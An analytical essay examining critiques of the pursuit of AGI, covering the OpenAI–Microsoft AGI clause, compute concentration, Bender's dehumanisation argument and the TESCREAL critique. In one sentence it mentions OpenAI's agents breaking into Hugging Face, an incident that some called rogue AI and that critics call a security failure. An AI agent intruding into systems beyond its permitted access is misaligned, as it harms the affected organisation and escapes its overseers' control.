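The promise of AGI makes a program that predicts words look like a solution to unrelated problems. The linguists cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who suggested using AI against homelessness and traffic, and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, who said that nobody should worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. The promise also lets people avoid thinking about how everyone else will live. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" and make goods almost free, and Altman has proposed a "universal basic compute" that would give each person a share of computing power. The promise also helps companies get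 what they want from governments.

Schmidt's argument is the weakest of these. Luccioni and LaCroix note that the programs most useful for climate modelling and for finding new materials are mostly far smaller than large language models and don't generate text, so people could pay for those programs without building AGI. The other examples show powerful people making large promises, but they don't show that the promises persuaded anyone.

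Stargate is better evidence because the promise came with a spending plan. On 21 January 2025, Altman, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle joined President Trump to announce up to $500 billion of spending on data centres over four years. Son said that superintelligence would follow AGI and solve problems nobody had expected to solve. The money was to come from private investors, but Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. It is hard to imagine a president doing this for ordinary business software, but he might well have done it for a plan to stay ahead of China, which was also part of the appeal.

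Hanna and Bender's other example is a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI, which the House of Representatives passed in its 2025 budget bill. Supporters argued mainly that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and help China, and someone could believe both without expecting AGI. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so the promise of AGI did little to help the companies there.

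### The AGI clause

In OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the word "AGI" had legal consequences. OpenAI announced in July 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). VentureBeat reports that the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI as its charter defines it, and that Microsoft would have no rights to that system.

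The clause was a safeguard against what the critics fear. If OpenAI built a machine that could do most of the world's work, one large shareholder would not automatically control it. But six people would decide whether it counted as AGI, and each company had a motive to define AGI in its own favor. OpenAI would gain by announcing AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from a test that was very hard to pass.

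In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, it and OpenAI added a category called "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once the board found, using a method that Microsoft had approved, that OpenAI's technology could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft's share of that maximum was $92 billion at the time. The widely reported $100 billion threshold, which Willison traces to a December 2024 article in The Information, comes from this clause. Because OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, the clause meant roughly that Microsoft would keep its privileges until OpenAI was able to pay it in full. A company could pass this test by selling enough advertising, which makes it a very odd definition of intelligence, though a sensible way to settle a debt.

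The Decoder reports that Microsoft had also agreed not to develop its own AGI until 2030. This is probably the clearest case of the goal itself reducing competition, because it restrained one of the few companies rich enough to compete. An agreement announced in October 2025 lifted the restriction (Microsoft, 2025), and under another announced the following April, the payments no longer depended on AGI (Microsoft, 2026).

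| Terms | Who would decide that OpenAI had reached AGI | What would happen then |
|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI's non-profit board | Microsoft would get no rights to the AGI system |
| Added in 2023 | The board, by a method Microsoft approved | Microsoft's exclusive rights would end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify it | Exclusivity and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would end, but Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 |
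| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing: the licence runs to 2032, and the payments, now capped, run to 2030 |

As late as February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had said in a joint statement published by OpenAI that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Willison concludes that the April terms ended the clause. So when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, no payment in the published terms depended on whether he was right. The partnership continued without the clause. As of October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services.

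### How concentrated the industry is

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI uses 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably use less than half. Much of the rest runs less ambitious systems, such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

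The developers' share of the world's computing power could rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doubts they could keep growing that fast, because the industry's spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

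Universities have nearly disappeared from among the leading developers. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI identified in 2025, companies made 87 and universities made one on their own, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. Which models count as notable is a matter of judgement, but no reasonable list would reverse the result. Developers published open-source training code for only four of the 95, so outsiders can seldom check how a company built its model or repeat the work.

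In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its first public sale of shares had raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, had called the sale a record before the banks used their option to buy extra shares. The share price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, and private investors had put in $65 billion in May, bringing the total Anthropic raised in seven months to about $183 billion. By comparison, private investment in all American AI companies was $285.9 billion in the latest Stanford report, according to Quartz.

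The seven companies were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. All of them sell chips, components or computing power, so some of their money will probably come back to them as orders. Google and Microsoft also offer their own AI models. Counting the leading developers as separate competitors therefore makes the industry look less concentrated than it is.

### Fixed costs

Economists would expect much of this whatever the companies said they were building. Suppose that training a model costs F, that serving one customer costs c, and that there are n customers. The average cost per customer is

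F/n + c

If training a model cost $5 billion, a company with 10 million customers would have to recover $500 from each, while a company with 500 million would have to recover only $10. The larger company could charge less, attract more customers and pay for the next model. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip for much the same reason, since a modern chip factory is enormously expensive and is profitable only if it runs near capacity. TSMC has never made AGI its mission, yet it dominates its industry more thoroughly than OpenAI dominates its own.

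The critics can answer that F is partly a choice. A company that wanted a good translator or a tool for searching legal documents would have a much smaller training bill, and more organisations could afford to compete. Stanford HAI offers some support for this, reporting that OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and does about as well on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its data. Bender and colleagues recommended a similar approach to data in 2021.

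But customer demand also raises F. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Epoch AI saw explosive demand for models that write software and act as agents. These customers often want the best model available, and a company could spend billions trying to supply it without any interest in AGI.

### Open models and falling prices

Anyone can download the parameters of an "open-weight" model. The best of these models are mostly Chinese and trail the leading American models by months. Quartz reports that in March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percentage points behind Anthropic's, although Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. A large advantage in chips evidently gives a fairly short lead. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, releases open-weight models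 and also says it aims to build AGI, so the goal doesn't always lead a company to keep its models to itself.

Open weights make users more independent of the developer. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines and adapt it, and the developer can't withdraw it or raise the price. But open weights do much less to spread control over research, because the hospital receives a finished product whose training data the developer has already chosen. The developer usually doesn't publish the code, and it may stop giving away new models when doing so no longer suits it.

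Prices have a similar effect. The 2025 edition of Stanford's report found that the cost of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 had fallen more than 280-fold in two years. People with very little money can therefore use systems that only a few companies could have built in 2022. The newest work, however, has been getting more expensive. Epoch AI reports that renting a processor for an hour cost about 30% more in 2026, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. This makes it harder for a university to train a competing model, even though using last year's model has become cheaper.

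### Whether attacks on "AI" help the companies

Luccioni, who works on AI's environmental effects, and LaCroix, a philosopher, agree that too few organisations control the most advanced models. But they think many protesters make this worse by attacking "AI" as if it were one thing. The term covers chatbots, hiring software, data centres and imaginary future machines, and a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Treating them as a single powerful force repeats what the companies say in their advertising. If a company's opponents warn that its product could end civilisation, investors may conclude that the product is very valuable.

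Luccioni and LaCroix also think this way of talking hides who is responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people discussed rogue AI, but they see a company's security failure that ordinary negligence and product safety law could deal with. They would rather enforce existing laws, including antitrust and consumer protection, and write new ones for particular uses, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions in hiring. They warn that strict licences and expensive compliance rules might protect the leading companies from smaller competitors.

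Their advice to name the particular system is sound, and Bender would agree with it. Their account of the alarm is less convincing, because they attribute it mainly to the heads and investors of AI companies. Bengio and Yudkowsky want those companies to stop, and neither has an advanced model to sell. Even a warning that raises a company's share price can be true. The worry about licences also depends on the details, as they acknowledge. One rule they criticise, a 2023 order by President Biden, required reports only from developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which exempted small developers and put the burden on the richest.

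### Telling the goal from the economics

The best evidence that the goal matters would be spending that ordinary sales could not justify. OpenAI's spending before ChatGPT fits, but today's spending is harder to interpret. Anthropic's revenue is large enough that an investor could buy its shares without believing in AGI, but its $1.5 trillion valuation is about 23 times its annualised revenue in September 2026, so the buyers must expect a great deal of growth. The forecasts that companies show their boards would help settle this. Ordinary economics is enough to explain a data centre that is expected to pay for itself through sales of coding tools. But if the forecast works only when AI takes over most office work, something very like AGI is part of the reason for building it.

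Epoch AI projects that once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the available computing power, they can keep up their recent growth only if the industry more than doubles its spending every year. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Over the next few years, a company that kept expanding at that rate before the economy sped up would be betting that AI will have this effect, while one that slowed down to match its sales would be behaving like any other business with high fixed costs.

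Microsoft and OpenAI removed the word "AGI" from their payment terms and remained partners, and Anthropic seldom uses it but raised more money than anyone else. These cases are weaker evidence, but they suggest that the label matters little. The ambition behind it may still matter a great deal.

One could test whether promising AGI brings companies political influence by comparing the favours AI companies receive with those similar industries got without that promise. American states were giving data centres tax breaks well before ChatGPT, usually in the hope of jobs and investment. If AI companies now get much more than that, and legislators cite AGI as the reason, this would support the critics' claim. Trump's help for Stargate is some evidence for the claim, though the Senate's vote on the moratorium is evidence against it.

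On present evidence, high fixed costs and strong demand seem to explain most of the concentration, while the goal seems to explain mainly why the spending began so early and rose so steeply. If every company gave up on AGI, five owners would still have most of the computers. Some remedies would work whatever the cause, and without anyone giving up the goal. Strubell and colleagues wanted governments to fund shared computing centres for researchers, and competition authorities can examine the effects of Google and Microsoft owning part of a rival.

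## The claim to cover the whole of human experience

Bender also has a moral objection to AGI, which would remain even if every university had as many processors as OpenAI. She thinks that people who set out to build a machine that can do everything a person can do end up with a smaller idea of what a person is. Bender was already making this case to cognitive scientists in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Bender (2024) then published it as a paper, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, and she gave a new version to a humanities audience in February 2026. One can reconstruct the argument this way:

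- Premise 1: Engineers can train and test a machine only on what they can record, such as text, pictures and scores.
- Premise 2: Much of being human doesn't appear in such records.
- Premise 3: Anyone who says that the machine equals a person has to treat the recorded part as all that counts.
- Conclusion: The pursuit of AGI dehumanises people.

Bender defines dehumanising someone as failing to see them as fully human, or saying or doing something that implies they aren't. To be fully human is to be entitled to all human rights, to have an inner life and point of view as much as anyone else, and to be "welcomed and known as one's full self". Her definition doesn't mention ability. The first two premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends mostly on the third.

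### Brains, data sets and points of view

Neuroscientists often describe the brain as a computer, and technology companies describe the computer as a brain. Bender relies on a 2021 paper by Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who think this credits the mind with "less complexity than is owed" and the computer with "more wisdom than is due". They also connect the metaphor with an old habit of ranking reason above emotion, which people have used to justify putting men above women and one race above another. In 1985 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly complained that people who talk about machines as if they were human start talking about humans as if they were machines. He said that articles on computer-assisted teaching described pupils as if they were Pavlov's dog.

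But the computational metaphor doesn't have to diminish people, because an account of how people think need not cover everything about them. Van Rooij and colleagues, who argue that nobody can reach AGI by learning from data, still find it useful to treat human cognition as computation.

Bender calls data sets that pass as a fair sample of the world "ground lies", a pun on "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the answers that count as correct. Somebody decided where to collect the data, what to filter out, which labels to use and who would apply them. Bender quotes Deborah Raji, lead author of the paper about Grover's museum, who wrote in 2020 that data sets built "in and for white spaces" represent a constructed reality. Raji added that accuracy figures calculated without her experience put her in real danger. A face-recognition program can score very well on a test set with few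 Black faces and then identify the wrong Black man to the police. This is a serious fault, but developers can reduce it by collecting better data, whether or not they want to build AGI.

The objection about points of view has more to do with generality. Bender borrows the phrase "view from nowhere" from the philosopher Donna Haraway, who argued in 1988 that all knowledge comes from people in particular places. Someone searching the web to find out whether a drug is safe in pregnancy might see pages from a hospital, the manufacturer and a group of parents, and can decide whom to trust. A chatbot may merge all three into one confident-sounding paragraph. Links to sources help if people follow them. Bender sees the same attitude in computer scientists who call medicine or history a "domain", as if their own skill applied everywhere. She replies that knowing how to automate things is one kind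 of expertise among others.

Bender also complains that companies hide the people who make their products work. OpenAI says that 260 physicians helped with ChatGPT Health, and according to Bender they annotated 600,000 of the model's answers, or about 2,300 each. OpenAI advertised these doctors rather than hiding them, but it mainly used their number to give the product authority. Bender also objects to software that claims to detect criminality or sexual orientation from photographs, and to the habit of presenting machines as white. Apple released its assistant Siri in 2011 but gave it no African American voices until 2021. Companies could do all of these things without any interest in AGI, so these practices are weak evidence against that goal in particular.

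### A sentence about Pokémon

In the 2026 lecture, Bender showed her audience a Japanese sentence that means roughly "According to the teacher, girls like Pokémon more than boys do." She asked what the sentence means and what a speaker means by uttering it. Anyone who knows Japanese can answer the first question, but the answer to the second depends on who is talking to whom. A shopkeeper might say it to explain an order for more stock. A father might say it to reassure a daughter whose classmates think Pokémon is for boys. A colleague who doubts the teacher's judgement might stress "according to the teacher" to avoid vouching for the claim.

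Bender thinks reading works in much the same way, although a reader can't ask the writer to explain. She quotes the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who wrote that the tie between a speaker and a text is "distended and complicated" but still there. She also cites studies that link children's reading comprehension to their grasp of other people's minds. Bender therefore sees the text as only part of what people do when they write and read.

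This is her most persuasive example of something a test of output leaves out. A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War wants the student to think about them, and the student hasn't done that if a machine writes the essay, even if it writes a better one. But in many cases people mostly want the output. Passengers who need a bus timetable in another language don't usually care whether the translator had anything to convey.

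### What the builders say they are building

None of the leading companies says that AGI will cover the whole of human experience. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, and the grid from Google DeepMind's researchers covers non-physical tasks. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website based on Gebru and Torres's work, lists several builders' definitions. Peter Voss, an early AGI developer, limits AGI to cognitive abilities, excluding physical ones. The broadest definition is by Pennachin and Goertzel, who wanted a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings".

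Pennachin and Goertzel come closest to making a claim about experience, but they meant that the program would have an inner life of its own. They didn't say that it would know what it is like to give birth or to lose a parent. A critic who accuses AI companies of claiming to cover all of human experience is therefore objecting to a claim the companies haven't made.

Hanna and Bender found a blunter statement in a 1956 report by Marvin Minsky, who called human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". Many people find this claim offensive. Even if it is true, we are machines that can suffer, love and have rights, so it diminishes us only if one also assumes that machines don't matter.

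The critics have a better case when a claim about tasks turns into a claim about people. In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks, but they called it an anthropocentric bias to object that language models have no bodies. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition was already anthropocentric, since it took human abilities as the standard, and some of those abilities involve controlling a body. He was responding to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the comment on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues could reply that they said "almost all". But they do seem to have made the standard easier to meet by leaving out something that people have and language models lack, as Bender's third premise would predict.

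In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the comment's reasoning to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. He argued that when we judge a person by their conversation, we also know that they have a human brain, so the same conversation is weaker evidence about a machine. This is a good argument against inferring too much from output, but it doesn't show that functionalists think less of people, because a functionalist can believe that people do a great deal that no machine yet does.

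### The comparison with deafblind people

In a blog post of December 2021, Agüera y Arcas criticised what he called "modality chauvinism", the assumption that forming concepts requires a particular sense. According to Philosophy Now's *What’s Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, he considered what can be inferred from the successful teaching of deafblind children. He cited Helen Keller and Daniel Kish, a blind man who navigates by clicking his tongue and listening to the echoes.

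Bender calls this use of disabled people's experiences "especially pernicious". She finds it dehumanising to liken deafblind people to a machine. She also objects that Agüera y Arcas can't show that language models have inner lives and relationships, as people do, so the comparison doesn't raise the models' standing. She criticises Chen and colleagues' comment for the same reason. The closest passage to such a comparison in that comment is about Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations, they wrote, "in no way diminished his intelligence".

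Her objection has a long history behind it. *Language Is a Poor Heuristic for Intelligence* describes how people have treated anyone who struggles with the usual form of language as simple-minded or even subhuman. Many now make the opposite mistake with chatbots and assume that a fluent program must be intelligent. Disabled people might understandably not want to be the standard example in a debate about machines.

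The reply is that the comparison is about which senses a learner needs, not anyone's worth. If sight were necessary for forming concepts, blind people would have no concepts. They do have them, so sight isn't necessary. This argument depends on blind people's full intelligence, as the argument about Hawking depends on his. Bender's charge is fair against the statement that language models are like deafblind people, but not against the argument about senses.

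That argument proves rather little, however. Kish can hear, and Keller could touch, smell and taste. Hawking grew up able to walk and talk, and Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, noted that Hawking remained an embodied person who acted for himself. These examples show that no single sense is necessary, but they leave open whether a system could form concepts with no senses at all. Experiments are a better way to find out. Abdou and colleagues tested what text-only models had learned about colour without needing to compare the models with blind people.

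Agüera y Arcas is a careful opponent on such matters. When Bender argues against judging people's character from photographs, the works she cites include a 2017 essay he wrote with Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov.

### Seven ideologies and eugenics

Gebru and Torres make a historical version of the charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the paper in which they also argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements or sets of beliefs:

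| Name | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for example to live indefinitely |
| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from around 1990, which looked forward to many kinds of posthuman minds |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon, and it may then improve itself very quickly |
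| Cosmism (in its modern form) | Our descendants should settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better; Yudkowsky founded the community |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Torres, a former longtermist, told Truthdig in 2023 that the acronym began as a way to save words, because listing every influential person's ties to the movements had made the paper unmanageable. Torres gave the example of Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, worked closely with Goertzel, had strong ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

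Gebru and Torres argue that the goal of AGI descends from eugenics through transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their account of two waves. In the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. In the second, which began in the 1990s, genetic engineering and other technology made it seem possible to change people within a single generation. The link between transhumanism and the first wave is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and, as Globaia notes, had a role in the British Eugenics Society. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, concludes that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build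 AGI. As evidence, Gebru and Torres point to the movement's preoccupation with IQ, and to prominent longtermists who have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.

The personal connections are real. Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, also wrote a cosmist manifesto, and Gebru told Truthdig that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. But the goal is older than most of the ideologies in the bundle. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues wrote the Dartmouth proposal two years before Huxley's essay, and transhumanism became an organised movement only in the late 1980s. Gebru also thinks that early AI research had eugenic undertones, but that is a weaker connection than descent from eugenics. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about who revived the goal around 2000 and who funded it than about where the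 idea of a thinking machine came from.

An idea's origin also doesn't determine whether it is true or useful. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, gave it the form that researchers now use to measure bias in language models. A bad origin is still a reason to check for inherited assumptions. Raymond Cattell, one of the psychologists behind the theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI, advocated eugenics. That is a reason to ask whether the ten abilities in their definition favour some groups of people over others, but only research on the tests can answer that.

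In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. The objection is sound, though it appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who wants to build AGI shares the views in the bundle, so we can't infer from the bundle what a particular engineer believes, or whether her reasons for wanting AGI are bad.

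### Hope and fear as one belief

According to Hanna and Bender, believers in AGI expect one of two futures. Either a machine with the right values brings limitless abundance and people live on in posthuman forms, or a superintelligence wipes everyone out. They cite the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example of the hope and Yudkowsky of the fear. Torres told Truthdig that the two camps imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The attack further strained relations between the camps, but the religious news service RNS (2026) reports that Torres still considers their differences "familial".

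Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen have a lot in common. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will largely determine what happens. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible, or centuries away, has reason to reject both Andreessen's hope and Yudkowsky's fear.

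But people can agree about what a technology would do and disagree about whether to build it. In 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, while Edward Teller campaigned for it. Both sides thought it could probably be built and would be immensely destructive. Nobody would call their views two versions of one belief in any sense that mattered to the decision. Besides, many people who fear AGI don't share the supposed utopia. Bengio and Hinton came to their worries through research on neural networks, and a person can fear losing control of a machine without wanting to colonise space. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

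The idea of a single belief fits the companies much better. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the dangers of AGI as a reason for building it themselves, so for them fear had much the same result as hope. Gebru and Torres add that a company that describes its work as safety research can avoid blame for harm its products already cause. Their suspicion is reasonable to the extent that a company's warnings don't change what it builds or releases.

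### People's worth and machines' output

Critics of AGI often combine a moral claim, that people are more than their measurable output, with an empirical one, that machines will not match that output. The empirical claim has become much harder to defend in 2026. Almost no human mathematicians could have done Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, and general-purpose models now do many kinds of office work, though not yet reliably.

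The moral claim would still hold even if machines matched people at everything. Nobody lost any rights when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. People also differ enormously in ability, and most of us don't think their worth differs accordingly. Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories after his operation, but he was no less a person than before. Bender's definition of being fully human allows for this because it depends on rights, an inner life and acceptance by others, so no benchmark score could refute the moral claim.

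Defending human dignity by listing things machines can't do is therefore a mistake, since the next model may do them. The moral claim has plenty of other support. Faith and Leadership's *Tuesday's News & Ideas* (2026) cites an NPR report that Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published that May, warned of AI "undermining what it means to be human". Christians who believe God gave people their dignity don't need to take a position on how well language models perform.

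Even if a person's worth doesn't depend on output, wages usually do, so someone who accepts the moral claim still has good reason to care whether the empirical claim is true. Bruce Barcott admired Bender's 2026 lecture, which he reported on for the newsletter AI Humanist, but remarked that she has the relative safety of a tenured professor. He is a writer who has to make a living, and he feels he can't refuse to use AI.

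The moral claim alone also doesn't make AGI a bad goal. Someone could try to build a machine that does every job and still believe that people matter for other reasons. To count against the goal, the argument needs evidence that pursuing it leads companies and governments to treat people as nothing more than their output. Researchers could check, for example, whether patients get less time with nurses after a hospital adopts AI, or whether people can still get a human being to reconsider a decision. Bender quotes Ali Alkhatib, a researcher who has written about people wronged by automated systems that give them no standing to complain. A legal right to appeal to a person would help them, and governments could introduce it whether or not anyone builds AGI.
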